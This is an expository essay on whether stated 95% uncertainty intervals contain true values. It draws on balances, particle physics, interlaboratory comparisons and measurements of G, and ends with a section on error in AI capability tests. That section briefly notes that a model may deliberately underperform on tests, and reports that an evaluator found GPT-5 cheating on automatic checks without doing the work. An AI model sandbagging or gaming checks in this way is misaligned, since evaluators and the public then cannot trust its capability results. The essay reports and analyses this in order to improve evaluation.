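Stoudt and colleagues go further and argue that these intervals are not meant to capture the true value at all. They illustrate this with seven random draws from a distribution, which divide the number line into eight slots. Over many repetitions of the whole exercise, the next draw is equally likely to fall in any slot, so seven adjacent slots capture it seven times out of eight, or 87.5% of the time. A Supplement 1 interval does the same with about a million draws. It captures a stated share of the output's distribution,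 and Stoudt and colleagues attribute much of the criticism to people who expected it to capture the mean.

In an extreme example named after the Greek goddess Nemesis, a quantity takes the value 1/9 with probability 1/3, the value 1/3 with probability 17/27, and the value 27 with probability 1/27. Its mean is about 1.25. The middle 75% of the distribution runs from 1/9 to 1/3, so the interval misses the mean every time, however many draws the computer makes. The distribution and its mean are fixed, and only the draws change. A credible interval for the mean, calculated from 53 observations with a suitable prior, contains the mean at close to the stated rate.

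The example is a weaker objection to Supplement 1 than it seems. Supplement 1 uses the output distribution to express what is known about one quantity, and the true value of that quantity need not be the mean of the distribution. Someone who held the beliefs in the example would expect the interval from 1/9 to 1/3 to contain the true value with probability 26/27, or 96%. This argument explains why the intervals fail some tests, but it creates a difficulty for their users. If the output distribution is a belief about the true value, the interval is a credible interval and the average-coverage theorem applies to it. If the distribution is something else, a customer can learn little about the object's mass from a percentage of it.

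### Counting experiments in particle physics

Particle physicists have tested Bayesian intervals with the true values fixed, and the results have been reassuring. Heinrich and colleagues consider an experiment that counts rare events to set an upper limit on their rate. In the simplest version, there is no background and the detector's efficiency is known exactly. With a flat prior, the 90% upper limit is 2.30 if the physicists see no events and 3.89 if they see one. Heinrich and colleagues prove that for every true rate, the upper limit is at or above that rate at least 90% of the time.

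Coverage jumps as the true rate changes because the number of events must be whole. If the true rate is 3.88, the limit is too low only when the experiment records no events, so coverage is about 98%. If the rate is 3.90, the limit is also too low when the experiment records one event, and coverage falls to 90%. Some excess coverage therefore occurs even without systematic error.

In *On Bayesian Treatment of Systematic Uncertainties in Confidence Interval Calculation*, Tegenfeldt and Conrad tested the coverage of Cousins and Highland's partly Bayesian method. They fixed the true rate and the true efficiency, then drew a new count and a new estimate of the efficiency in each simulated experiment. With an uncertainty of up to 40% in the efficiency, the 90% intervals contained the true rate 92% to 94% of the time. For true rates above 6, average coverage was 92% with no uncertainty in the efficiency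 and 94% with the largest. Uncertainty in the background affected coverage less. These results agree with the preliminary tests by Conrad and colleagues in which the estimate varied and the detector stayed the same.

The favourable result depends on drawing a new estimate each time, like recalibrating a balance before every weighing. The physicists' simulations therefore support Bayesian treatment of errors that a laboratory estimates anew for each measurement, with no consistent error in the estimates. They provide no evidence about a single calibration that a laboratory uses for years, or about a theoretical guess that nobody can repeat. In those cases the intervals can still fail far more often than stated; on the balance that reads 4 milligrams high, they fail 35% of the time.

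Heinrich and colleagues also warn that in other problems a 95% credible interval can have zero coverage at some true values, as in Hall's example.

### Customers who count and experimenters with one result

The practical reason to judge an interval by its success rate is that other people do. Many countries enforce rules like the one on underfilled biscuit packets by sampling, and the speaker at the 2014 workshop noted that commercial contracts often use similar tests, so stated uncertainties have to match the frequencies that occur in practice. *Bayes and Frequentism* (2013) warns that if a method's 68% ranges contain the true value only 30% of the time, quoting one of them is likely to mislead people about how accurate the result is.

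A rule for electromagnetic interference, the unwanted radio noise that electrical products emit, requires that at least 80% of a manufacturer's products comply with the limit, with a probability of at least 80%. The first percentage is a share of products, but the second is harder to interpret if every test uses the same imperfectly calibrated instrument. Carobbi and Pennecchi (2015), in *Bayesian Analysis of Repeated Measurements Affected by a Systematic Error*, treat it as a degree of belief and calculate how far below the limit the average reading must be.

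If a manufacturer tests five products and the calibration is perfect, the average must be below the limit by 1.51 times the standard deviation of the readings. If the calibration uncertainty is as large as that standard deviation, the multiple rises to 2.04. With 100 products, the multiples are 0.95 and 1.69. The second falls less because testing more products does not reduce the calibration error.

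A regulator wants to know how often bad products get through. Suppose a manufacturer's output is borderline, with exactly 80% of it complying, and the manufacturer tests a very large number of products. Whether the output passes then depends only on the instrument. It always passes if the instrument reads low by more than 0.84 times the calibration uncertainty, and otherwise it always fails. If calibration errors are spread as the manufacturer assumes, about 20% of instruments read low enough to pass the output and the other 80% fail it. That 80% is a real success rate for the regulator, who sees many instruments, but not for the manufacturer, who has one.

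Bayesians reply that a person who has a result should use it. A frequentist interval can have perfect coverage and still be absurd in a particular case. After a reading of −1.5 milligrams for a trace of residue, the interval x ± 1 runs from −2.5 to −0.5, which must be wrong because mass can't be negative. Mana and Palmisano found that a laboratory can't fix this by discarding negative intervals and measuring again, because the success rate then rises by an amount that depends on the unknown mass. Heinrich and colleagues describe the opposite problem, in which a 68% interval covers every physically possible value. The experimenter knows that this interval must be right, so it doesn't help to know that it keeps the average success rate at 68%.

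*No prior over nuisance parameters is required for credible intervals* (2026) offers a way to hold both views. It argues that before seeing a frequentist claim, a rational person should believe it with its stated probability, but may believe it more or less strongly afterward. The frequency describes the method, and the data then change the belief about the particular case.

These arguments show that coverage alone is not enough for a decision about one object. Success rates still matter to a believer, because the average-coverage theorem implies that someone who assigns 95% to each of many intervals for unrelated measurements must expect about 95% of them to be right. If only 70 out of 100 are, the priors were badly chosen. In D'Agostini's betting terms, the laboratories have paid 95 dollars for 100 tickets that return 70 dollars. Each interval may still have been an honest opinion, but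 the record gives the laboratories a reason to change their opinions about the next 100.

The theorem does not justify requiring 95% coverage on a particular balance. The technician's prior allows for balances that read 4 milligrams high, and she expects her intervals to miss the true value often if hers is one of them. A long run of misses on one balance is therefore much weaker evidence against her prior than the same number of misses spread over 100 laboratories.

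### Checking a belief by simulation

Many users of Bayesian methods do not hold the beliefs that their priors express. *Calibrating Bayesian Inference* (Liu, Williams and Hannig, 2025) observes that psychologists mostly use default priors for convenience. Such researchers cannot appeal to the coherence of their beliefs, so Liu and colleagues think they should justify their intervals by long-run performance. Liu and colleagues quote the statisticians Nancy Reid and David Cox, who considered it unacceptable for a method that expresses uncertain knowledge to "give systematically misleading conclusions" when used repeatedly.

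Lee, Nicholls and Ryder (2018), in *Calibration procedures for approximate Bayesian credible sets*, draw the parameter from the user's own prior and estimate how often an approximate interval contains it. This can reveal errors in the approximation but not a bad prior, because the check uses that same prior. Another kind of check deals with a wrong model of the data. In a simulation in *Calibrating general posterior credible regions* (2015), 95% credible intervals from an incorrect regression model succeeded between 87% and 94% of the time, and between 93% and 98% once the strength of the data's influence on the result was adjusted.

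*Bayesian Prediction-Powered Inference* (2024), a paper on combining a few human judgements with many automatic ones, describes another test, which looks directly for the problem that a constant bias causes. The researchers simulated 1,000 datasets, each with a different true value, and about 5% of the intervals missed. They then picked 20 of the true values that had been missed, held each one fixed, and simulated 1,000 new datasets for it. The intervals missed 4.49% of the time, so the original misses were due to chance rather than to the method failing at particular values.

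The collection of balances would fail this test. Laboratories whose interval x ± 4.38 has missed once would miss again about 44% of the time if they repeated the weighing with the same bias. Most misses come from a small number of very biased balances, so a first miss makes another much more likely. The test distinguishes a 95% success rate that each user can rely on from one that holds only on average, but in practice it requires knowing the true masses.

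Liu and colleagues recommend widening 95% credible regions until they have the stated coverage at every value of the parameters. Average coverage is then at least 95% for any prior. For a bias, though, this strict requirement leads back to the worst-case interval, which depends on a bound for that bias. *Testing whether a Learning Procedure is Calibrated* (2020) holds that some methods provably have the right coverage on average over their own priors, but that no method can be expected to have correct frequentist coverage in general.

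A less demanding tradition goes back to Donald Rubin, who argued in 1984 that applied Bayesians should also calculate how often their methods succeed. Paul Gustafson and Sander Greenland applied the idea to uncorrectable biases in *Interval Estimation for Messy Observational Data* (2009). They recommend Bayesian intervals for such studies even to frequentists, provided the analyst also simulates how the success rate changes when the biases come from distributions other than the prior.

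The technician's prior for the balance's bias is normal with mean 0 and standard deviation 2 milligrams, and s = 1. The table gives the success rate of her interval if the biases follow each of several other distributions that a colleague might find plausible.

| Actual distribution of biases (mg) | Success rate of x ± 4.38 | Half-width needed for 95% (mg) |
|---|---|---|
| Normal, mean 0, standard deviation 2 | 95% | 4.38 |
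| Uniform between −3 and 3 | 99% | 3.67 |
| Normal, mean 1, standard deviation 2 | 93% | 4.79 |
| Normal, mean 2, standard deviation 2 | 85% | 5.68 |
| Normal, mean 3, standard deviation 1 | 84% | 5.33 |

The interval still works well if the biases have a different distribution shape or a small average, but it works badly if balances of this type tend to read 2 or 3 milligrams high. A technician worried about that could report x ± 5.7, which succeeds at least 95% of the time under every distribution in the table. This interval is wider, but it doesn't depend on a single prior being right.

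Her result still depends on which distributions she lists. If she adds one with a standard deviation of 4 milligrams, the half-width rises to about 8, and she could always add a wider one. Liu and colleagues make the same criticism of trying out alternative priors, since an analyst can nearly always find an extreme prior that overturns a conclusion. The simulation doesn't show which distributions are plausible, but a reader can see from it which assumption matters most. Here, that is whether balances of this make tend to err in the same direction, which the manufacturer can find out by testing a few dozen of them.

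## How often published intervals have contained the true value

The three readings of "95%" also differ in how much they depend on whether a real population of biases exists and whether anyone can find out how large those biases are. Counting successes over many laboratories requires such a population, while people who treat the interval as a belief don't need one but still have reason to ask how accurate similar beliefs have been.

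The true value of a measured quantity is usually unknown, so researchers check old intervals against a substitute, such as a later and much more precise value. Henrion and Fischhoff's *Assessing Uncertainty in Physical Constants*, first published in 1986, did this for past measurements and recommended values of constants such as the speed of light. The stated uncertainties tended to be too small, which they compared to the overconfidence psychologists find when they ask people to estimate probabilities. Isaac's *Escape from Zanzibar* describes the same pattern in the values recommended between 1947 and 1965. The stated uncertainties kept shrinking, while the values often moved outside the range given a few years before.

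Youden (1961), in *Systematic errors in physical constants*, had already pointed to a likely cause. A laboratory often estimates its error from a series of observations made under carefully controlled conditions, which keep any bias constant.

### Counting disagreements

Most quantities have no later value good enough to serve as the truth. Bailey (2016), in *Not Normal*, avoided the problem by comparing published results with each other. For two measurements of the same quantity, x₁ and x₂, with standard uncertainties u₁ and u₂, Bailey calculated

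z = |x₁ − x₂| / √(u₁² + u₂²).

When two laboratories measure the same quantity, the true value cancels in the difference between their results. Dividing the size of that difference by its standard uncertainty gives z. If the errors are independent and normal, and both laboratories have stated their uncertainties correctly, z exceeds 2 in 4.6% of pairs and exceeds 5 in about one pair in two million.

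Bailey collected 41,000 measurements of 3,200 quantities from reviews of medical trials, tables of particle and nuclear physics, and interlaboratory comparisons, in which laboratories measure the same object or samples of the same material without knowing each other's results. Bailey also estimated how individual results must scatter to produce the observed differences. The last column of the table is calculated from those estimates. It gives how often x ± 1.96u would contain the true value if the results for each quantity scatter evenly around it.

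| Source of measurements | Pairs with z above 2 | Pairs with z above 5 | Implied success rate of 95% intervals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal errors, correctly stated | 4.6% | 0.00006% | 95% |
| Properties of stable particles | 9% | 0.7% | 91% |
| Nuclear physics | 16% | 3.3% | 88% |
| All particle physics | 16% | 2.4% | 86% |
| Medical trials | 18% | 2.0% | 85% |
| Comparisons among national laboratories | 23% | 6.2% | 82% |
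| All interlaboratory comparisons | 35% | 12% | 69% |

The medical figure is the hardest to interpret, since two trials of the same vaccine can disagree only because they enrolled different people or defined fever differently. The laboratories in the interlaboratory comparisons are at least meant to measure the same quantity, and their intervals have the worst coverage.

The interlaboratory errors also do not follow a normal distribution like the one in the balance example. If they did, and only 69% of intervals contained the true value because laboratories had understated the size of their errors, doubling the width of every interval would raise that share to 96%. With the distribution Bailey fitted, doubling the width raises it only to 87%, because a substantial minority of results are wrong by many times their stated uncertainty. Some of these are plain mistakes, as when one laboratory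 reported the radioactivity of a water sample as 139,352 ± 0.82 becquerels per kilogram and the true value was about 31.

Chemists have studied the gap most closely. In *Dark uncertainty*, Thompson and Ellison (2011) compared the standard uncertainties that laboratories calculate by the GUM's approach with the spread of results when different laboratories use the same method. In both routine analyses and comparisons among national laboratories, the calculated uncertainty was generally much smaller than the spread. Dark uncertainty is the part of the spread that the stated uncertainties do not explain. According to Bailey, in six of the 28 national comparisons they studied, the spread predicted from the stated uncertainties was less than a fifth of the observed spread.

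The Analytical Methods Committee's *Dark uncertainty* (2012) describes laboratories' measurements of lead in tuna. Based on the stated uncertainties, the results should have had a standard deviation of 0.031 parts per million, but the observed figure was 0.122, even after the analysts had discounted outliers. If the laboratories had all stated the same uncertainty, and their errors were normal and centred on the true concentration, only about 38% of their 95% intervals would have contained it.

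The guide attributes understated uncertainties to incomplete models as well as to habits and incentives. A chemist measuring a pesticide in food can account for the weighing and the volumes to within a percent or two, and still leave out how much of the pesticide stays behind in the sample. Chemists like to report small uncertainties, partly because customers tend to choose the laboratory that reports the smallest.

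### Do national laboratories do better?

At the 2014 thermometry workshop, one talk suggested that stated uncertainties are generally too small. A later speaker thought this was exaggerated and replied that the results of comparisons among national laboratories suggest otherwise.

Bailey's data partly support this. For physical quantities such as mass, length and voltage, results from the six national laboratories that reported most often disagreed about as much as expected. In the curve Bailey fitted to these results, about 5% of pairs have z above 2. For all the participating national laboratories, the figure is about 12%. The same six laboratories did much worse in chemical analysis, with about 28% of pairs above 2, so general competence can't explain their success with physical standards.

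Others who work on these comparisons are less reassured than the speaker. Toman and Possolo (2008) write in *Model Based Uncertainty Analysis in Inter-Laboratory Studies* that the spread between laboratories is often substantially larger than their stated uncertainties. The thermometry committee that held the workshop has since moved in that direction. The CCT Working Group for Key Comparisons' *Guide to the Analysis of CCT Key Comparison Results* (2026) recommends a random-effects model, which treats each laboratory's unexplained deviation as a draw from a common distribution and estimates the spread of that distribution from the results. Those who count successes over laboratories make the same assumption, but the model takes the standard deviation from data instead of from judgement.

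### Sixteen measurements of gravity

Newton's gravitational constant, G, sets the strength of the attraction between any two masses. It is hard to measure because the gravitational force between objects small enough to move around a laboratory is tiny. *Shades of Dark Uncertainty and Consensus Value* (Merkatas, Toman and colleagues, 2019) lists sixteen results obtained since 1982. In units of 10⁻¹¹ m³ kg⁻¹ s⁻², they range from 6.67191 to 6.67559, with a standard deviation of 0.00109, about four times the typical stated uncertainty of 0.00026.

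CODATA, the international committee that recommends values of the constants, puts G at 6.67430. Of the sixteen 95% intervals, taken as the result plus or minus 1.96 standard uncertainties, seven contain that value and six contain 6.67408, the consensus value that Merkatas and colleagues prefer. Both values come from the same disputed results, so both could be wrong. But at least half of the intervals must miss the true value, whatever it is, because no single number lies inside more than eight of them.

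Several experimenters later found errors in their own work. A Chinese group published 6.6699 ± 0.0007 in 1999 without correcting for the air that its large masses displaced or for their uneven density. After these and one further correction, the result is 6.67222, more than three stated uncertainties higher. A French group accidentally applied a density correction twice in its 2013 result. A German team's 1996 result, which is not among the sixteen, was 50 standard uncertainties from the accepted value, and Bailey notes that the team took eight years to trace the cause to a wrong assumption about one electrical component.

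CODATA handles the disagreement by multiplying every stated uncertainty by 3.9, which brings all sixteen results within about two enlarged uncertainties of the recommended value. A random-effects model instead adds the same variance to every result. The square root of that variance, called the dark uncertainty, is roughly √(0.00109² − 0.00026²), or about 0.0011. A typical laboratory that allowed for this disagreement would report its next result as ± 0.0021, although its own list of error sources would justify only ± 0.0005.

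### One balance in two laboratories

Two of the sixteen results came from the BIPM, near Paris. Its first torsion balance, which measures how far gravity twists a thin metal strip, gave 6.67559 ± 0.00027 in 2001. The bureau then rebuilt the apparatus and obtained 6.67554 ± 0.00016. Both results are well above the recommended value, and they differ from each other by less than a third of either stated uncertainty. Rebuilding the apparatus evidently did not remove whatever made the bureau's results differ from those of most other laboratories.

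In 2016 the BIPM sent the balance to the US standards institute, where Stephan Schlamminger and colleagues spent a decade repeating the measurement. Schlamminger worried that he might unconsciously steer the result toward the French one, so a colleague subtracted a secret number from the recorded weights of some of the masses and sealed the number in an envelope. Schlamminger nearly opened the envelope in 2022, but realised that he had overlooked an effect of air pressure. He opened it at a conference in July 2024.

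In April 2026, NIST announced a value of 6.67387 for the gravitational constant, which it said was 0.0235% below the French value. The abstract of *Redetermination of the Gravitational Constant with the BIPM torsion balance at NIST* (Schlamminger, Chao and colleagues, 2026) gives 6.67366 ± 0.00020. With either figure, the gap between the two laboratories' values is roughly seven times their combined standard uncertainty. At least one of the values is therefore wrong by 0.0008 or more, at least four times its stated uncertainty.

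A bias caused only by the hardware should have remained when the balance was moved across the Atlantic. The result changed, which suggests a cause that differed between the two experiments, such as the surroundings, the corrections or the modifications the Americans had made. The change does not show which laboratory has the larger bias, though the new value is closer to the recommended one.

Some of the error may still come from the design. Both teams measured G in two ways, by letting the strip twist freely and by holding it still with an electric force. Kumar (2026), in *Covariance scaling and a dual-mode torque diagnostic*, notes that the free method has given the higher value in every version of the balance. For the American data, Kumar finds that a small constant extra torque fits this difference better than a proportional error does. With the copper masses, that torque would shift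 G by about 61 parts per million, much less than the gap between the laboratories. In the French data, the difference between the methods is small enough to be chance.

Kumar also used the earlier results to test how surprising the new one was. With the uncertainties as stated, its probability was about one in 80 million. When Kumar multiplied all the uncertainties by about three, the factor that makes the earlier results agree with one another, the probability rose to 38%. This is modest support for treating G experiments as a population whose past errors indicate the size of future ones. The test is easy to pass because the factor also widens the new result's uncertainty. When Kumar widened only the earlier uncertainties, the new result still disagreed with the earlier ones.

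### Errors that every laboratory shares

All of these counts except the ones based on later values have a blind spot. Split the bias of laboratory i into a part c that all laboratories share and a part bᵢ of its own:

xᵢ = θ + c + bᵢ + random error.

When we subtract one laboratory's result from another's, both θ and c cancel. The spread of the results depends only on the bᵢ and the random errors, and their average converges to θ + c as the number of laboratories grows. As with a bound on the bias, comparing laboratories can therefore show that stated uncertainties are too small, but not that they are large enough.

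Suppose all the laboratories with balances had calibrated them with weights from one supplier, and these weights were 3 milligrams too light. Every balance would read 3 milligrams higher than it otherwise would. The biases would still have a standard deviation of 2 milligrams around their new average, so 95% of the intervals x ± 4.38 would contain the average of a large comparison, but only 73% would contain the true mass.

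Isaac recounts four measurements of the speed of light made between 1935 and 1941, one with a rotating mirror and three with an electrically controlled light shutter. They gave 299,774 ± 6, 299,771 ± 15, 299,771 ± 10 and 299,776 ± 14 kilometres per second. These results agree so closely that their spread alone would suggest the stated uncertainties were too large. In 1942 the physicist Raymond Birge combined them with other results into a recommended value of 299,776 ± 4. The speed of light is 299,792.458, so all four measurements were between 16 and 22 too low, and Birge's value was off by four times its stated uncertainty.

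Work outside this group of experiments revealed the error. During the war, British engineers guiding bombers by radar found that the official speed of light gave wrong distances and that a higher value largely removed the discrepancy. Carl Aslakson, an American surveyor, found the same problem with another radar system and in 1949 published 299,792.4 ± 2.4. By then two measurements that did not use radar had also given higher values.

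In 1957, Birge noted that eight earlier results, from six investigators using four methods, had agreed twice as well as their stated errors predicted. Birge suspected that experimenters look for sources of error only until their result comes close to the accepted value. Sealed envelopes like Schlamminger's guard against this. Bailey found a related pattern in the physics data, where two measurements agree better if they were published close together in time. If physicists' errors are correlated in this way, the success rates in the table are too high.

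Thermometry has a known deviation that laboratories share. In the comparisons the committee's guide covers, laboratories calibrate thermometers at fixed points such as the freezing point of indium, to which the International Temperature Scale of 1990 assigns 429.7485 kelvin. Because all the laboratories use the same assigned value, comparing their results cannot show whether that value is right. More direct measurements of temperature have since revealed significant differences from the scale. The laboratories' results may be correct as statements about the scale, but as estimates of physical temperature they contain a deviation that none of the comparisons could detect.

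The guide defines the reference value of a comparison as the best estimate of the true value. This assumes that the results, as a group, are roughly centred on the truth, and the guide requires methods understood well enough to justify that belief. The reports of several earlier comparisons were more cautious and stated that their reference value had no absolute significance.

### What each reading can take from the record

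The record is most useful to people who define coverage as the share of laboratories whose intervals contain the true value. Where many laboratories have measured the same things, they can use the observed spread of biases instead of an assumed one. In Bailey's interlaboratory data, 95% of pairs agree to within 9.0 combined uncertainties, instead of the expected 1.96, so a chemist with no better information would have grounds for an interval four or five times as wide as the usual one. The choice of population still matters, since the record of six excellent laboratories in mass and voltage is weak evidence of their record in chemistry.

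Many quantities have been measured too few times to check how often their published intervals contained the true value. Bailey left these out by including only quantities with at least five independent measurements. Bailey also warns that large errors are probably more common in results at the frontier of a field, because each improvement in sensitivity brings new sources of bias. If so, the record of older instruments overstates how often a new instrument's intervals will contain the true value.

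The record shows that a laboratory's bound on a fixed bias can be too small. A laboratory that bases its bound on its own list of known error sources is using the same information that produced the failed intervals for G. The spread between laboratories gives a better bound, but it would have been far too small for the speed of light in 1941.

If the 95% is read as a degree of belief, the record tests experts' judgement, because estimating the uncertainty from a constant bias usually requires some. Someone who had paid 95 cents for each of D'Agostini's $1 tickets on the sixteen intervals for G would have spent $15.20 and got back at most $8. An expert who knows this can still hold a 95% belief about the next measurement of G, but should attach it to a much wider interval than the known errors suggest.

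## What is known about the error in AI capability tests

Physicists measured the same constants in many laboratories over decades and learned from the results that their stated uncertainties were too small. AI testing has a much shorter record, the models change quickly, and their developers do much of the testing. Anthropic, the US company that makes Claude, published safety results for three successive versions of its most capable model between June and November 2026. The company ran most of the tests of the second version, Claude Mythos 5.1, in-house, according to the *System Card* (2026), the safety document published with the model.

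### How a capability test works

A capability test uses a set of tasks with checkable results, such as repairing a program or breaking into a practice computer network. The evaluator runs the model on each task, usually inside software that lets it carry out commands and see what happens, and marks each attempt. The score is the share of tasks the model completes.

Before running a test, the evaluator has to decide how to get the model's best work, a process called elicitation. This includes writing instructions, choosing tools, limiting time or computing power, and sometimes training the model further on similar tasks. The developer then compares the test result with a capability threshold, usually alongside other evidence such as trials with human experts.

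Thresholds are often descriptions rather than scores, so someone has to judge what test result would meet them. A model meets OpenAI's "Critical" threshold for cyberattacks if it can either find and exploit unknown flaws of every severity in many well-defended real systems without human help, or plan and carry out new kinds of attack on hardened targets when given only a goal. Google DeepMind's cyber threshold instead depends on how much extra harm a model would cause. Anterola, Ball and colleagues (2026) point out in *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* that one model could therefore meet OpenAI's lower threshold, "High", without meeting Google DeepMind's.

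Suppose an evaluator gives a model 200 tasks and the model completes 80, a score of 40%. If the tasks are a random sample of the kind of work the evaluator cares about, the standard error s is √(0.4 × 0.6 / 200), or about 3.5 percentage points, and the usual 95% interval runs from about 33% to 47%.

Models often respond differently to the same task, so the score also varies between runs. Suppose this model always completes 60 of the tasks, completes 40 of them half the time, and never completes the other 100. Its score then has a standard deviation of 1.6 points from run to run, and averaging ten runs reduces this to 0.5. But averaging reduces s, which also accounts for the choice of tasks, only from 3.5 to 3.1 points, because every run uses the same 200 tasks. Writing new tasks would help more, since a single run on 2,000 tasks has a standard error of 1.1 points.

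Now suppose that the model would always complete 30 of the 100 failed tasks if it had a debugging tool that the evaluator didn't supply. Its expected score with the tool would be 55%, so the elicitation shortfall δ is 15 points. Every run lacks the tool, so every run fails the same 30 tasks. In the notation used for the balance,

x = θ − δ + random error,

where θ is now the model's capability, and −δ takes the place of the bias b. The interval x ± 1.96s contains 55% less than once in a hundred tests with 200 tasks, and practically never with 2,000. An evaluator who reran the test ten times would see ten scores close to 40% and might well take their agreement as a sign of accuracy.

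### Why the shortfall is one-sided

A balance can read high or low, but δ is zero or more because of how evaluators define capability for this purpose. Write μ(m) for the expected score with a given elicitation method m. Capability is the highest expected score that any allowed method achieves, and the shortfall of the evaluator's own method m₀ is

δ = max μ(m) − μ(m₀),

which can't be negative. The definition depends on which methods count. With unlimited retraining, someone could turn a weak model into what is effectively a different, stronger one, so the list has to stop somewhere, for example at what a well-funded attacker could do with the access the developer plans to offer. Two evaluators who draw that line differently will have different values of δ for the same test.

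Other definitions give errors in both directions. Jo and Wilson (2026), in *Position*, propose that evaluators write a model's score on a question as

score = true score + shift from phrasing + shift from settings + shift from context + random error.

They assume that the shift from phrasing averages zero over all the natural ways of asking a question. The true score is then a kind of average over phrasings, and a particular phrasing can lower the result as easily as raise it. They also note that test designers normally write only one phrasing per question, so the shift cannot average out within a question. Phrasing shifts can still partly cancel across many questions, because each question has its own phrasing. The settings and the context are usually the same for the whole test, so their effect stays constant however many questions it has.

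Suppose three methods give expected scores of 40%, 44% and 55%. The average is about 46%, so as estimates of typical performance, the first method is 6 points too low and the third is 9 points too high. If capability means the highest of the three scores, the first method underestimates it by 15 points and the third is exact. The average may suit a company choosing an office assistant, but it is the wrong quantity for a threshold about weapons or cyberattacks, because a person who wants to misuse a model can use whichever method works best. A model may also underperform deliberately, which would add to the shortfall.

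Scores can still be too high for other reasons. One is contamination, which means the model was trained on the tasks or their answers. Models can also cheat, for instance by finding a way to pass the automatic check without doing the work. The evaluation organisation METR used AI to review the reasoning of OpenAI's GPT-5 and detected many cases of cheating (*Progress Report June-August 2025*, 2025).

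Elicitation itself can inflate a score. If an evaluator tries 20 prompts, each with an expected score of 40%, on separate samples of 200 tasks and reports the best result, that result will average between 46% and 47%. Testing the winning prompt again on new tasks corrects this. New tasks also help with contamination, and reading the model's attempts helps with cheating. None of these remedies reduces δ, because a model that lacks a tool will still lack it on new tasks.

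### How developers word a finding below a threshold

Developers present these findings as judgements. A model reaches CB-2, Anthropic's second threshold for chemical and biological weapons, if it can in effect replace the experts whose scarcity limits the development of new weapons. In June 2026, Anthropic judged that Claude Fable 5 did not cross this threshold, but described this as "a much less clear judgment than for previous models". In September, it concluded "with some uncertainty" that Mythos 5.1 "falls short of the CB-2 threshold".

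OpenAI had assessed its earlier models at the High level for cyberattacks. In August 2026, after preliminary tests of Astra, then an upcoming model, it wrote that "we cannot rule out Critical capability level at this time". This wording suits a one-sided error better than "below the threshold" does. A model that breaks into a hardened system in a fair test has shown that it can, but a model that fails might still succeed with a better method. Weak elicitation therefore makes "below the threshold" harder to support without weakening the claim that "we can't rule it out".

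None of these statements includes a percentage or an estimate of how much the tests might have missed. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, grades its main claims in words such as "unlikely", "somewhat unlikely" and "very unlikely". It lists as limitations that Anthropic's models might have stronger covert capabilities, and might recognise tests more often, than the company believes. Either would cause a constant error across repeated tests of one model, and the report does not estimate the size of either error. Since February 2026, Anthropic's policy has put less weight on yes-or-no thresholds and more on overall assessments of risk, according to *Section 2*, a summary of part of an earlier system card.

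When developers report error bars, they often use them to compare models. Anthropic found Mythos 5.1 slightly less accurate than its predecessor on factual questions, but the difference was within error bars. Such a comparison is fairly safe from a constant bias because anything the tests miss equally in both models cancels, just as a technician can know the difference between two masses better than either mass. The bias doesn't cancel if the evaluator has had months to find good prompts for the old model and a week for the new one. It also doesn't cancel when the evaluator compares one model's ability with a threshold, because there is no second model with the same bias.

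A developer can allow for weak elicitation with a safety margin, setting the test result that triggers action below the level it worries about. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) recommends margins because dangerous abilities could appear unexpectedly. It scored twelve companies' safety policies against 65 criteria taken from established risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The totals ranged from 8% to 34%. Every company scored below 25% on defining how much risk it would accept, and thresholds often used words such as "severe" without a measurable condition.

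A margin for test error has to be subtracted from a threshold score, and that score is often missing. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, who reviews system cards as they come out, agreed with Anthropic in *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (2026) that Mythos 5.2, released in November, had not reached CB-2, but objected that the company had not made clear what higher result would have triggered the threshold. The objection is fair, because without such a figure an outsider can't tell how far below the line the model was, or how much the tests would have to have underestimated it to change the finding. Anthropic's September card does mention a wider safety margin, but that margin allows for imperfect filters rather than for tests that missed something. It means that the filters on the public model will go on blocking some harmless requests about cybersecurity.

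The law gives AI developers' safety frameworks some force. Under the European Union's AI Act, developers of the most capable general-purpose models can show that they comply by signing a code of practice. Signatories must give the EU's AI Office a framework that meets specified risk-management criteria, according to Stelling and colleagues. California requires large developers to publish their frameworks, with fines of up to $1 million for violating them. But Stelling and colleagues find the commitments so vague that an outsider would struggle to tell whether a company had kept them.

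Anterola and colleagues try to convert company thresholds into expected harm, which is the number of attacks multiplied by the chance that each succeeds and the damage each does. They do this for cyberattacks, starting from an estimate of about $500 billion a year in global cybercrime damage, with a 90% confidence interval from $100 billion to $1 trillion. They describe their inputs as judgements chosen for illustration. For biological weapons, they conclude that the evidence is too thin for an estimate. Their evidence of what models can do includes a simulated 32-step attack on a company network, which they call the best available public proxy and not a direct estimate of real attackers' success. Any shortfall in that test would carry over directly into the harm estimate.

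### One model, several scores

Evaluators can measure part of δ by testing one model in two ways. If method A gives an expected score of θ − δ_A and method B gives θ − δ_B, then θ cancels in the difference, as it did between two laboratories:

score with B − score with A = δ_A − δ_B + random error.

Because δ_B can't be negative, δ_A must be at least as large as the gap between the scores, apart from random error. For example, if two fair tests of the same model differ by 8 points, the lower score is at least 8 points too low. By contrast, a disagreement between two balances shows that at least one is wrong but not which. If the two test scores agree, both methods may still miss the same ability, as when laboratories share a bias.

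Anthropic published such a pair of scores in September 2026. Claude Fable 5.1, which is publicly available, and Claude Mythos 5.1, which only vetted customers can use directly, are the same model with different safeguards. *The Cage Is in the Table Now* (paddo, 2026) reports that Fable scored 5.1 points lower on Terminal-Bench, a test of command-line work, because its cyber safeguards interfered with tasks unrelated to cyberattacks. An outside evaluator who could test only the public version would therefore underestimate the model's capability on this test by about 5 points or more.

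paddo also describes an earlier case in which the cause was hidden at first. In July, users complained that Fable 5 had become less capable. An outside testing group took a day to establish that the model itself was unchanged. A filter was passing the hardest tasks to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8. Rerunning the same tests through the same public service would have gone on producing the lower scores.

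These gaps don't necessarily affect Anthropic's own threshold findings, because the company can test the model without the safeguards. It also keeps "helpful-only" versions, which have no safeguards at all. Otherwise, a refusal in a test of dangerous abilities would count as a failure. Anthropic reports which version it used in each test, and has outside evaluators test versions with harmlessness training, without it, or both. An outsider's result can therefore fall further below the model's true ability than the developer's, even on identical tasks, because the two have different access.

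Some shortfalls come from the people and products around the model. To assess Mythos 5.2 on biology, Anthropic gave participants difficult assignments, one on viruses that infect bacteria and another on rare-earth elements. In the results, which Mowshowitz quotes, graders estimated that reproducing the submissions without the model would have taken 15 working days, compared with 8.4 for the earlier Opus 5.5. Thirteen of the 16 people on the virus assignment said they could not have completed it within 16 hours without the model. But no report scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility.

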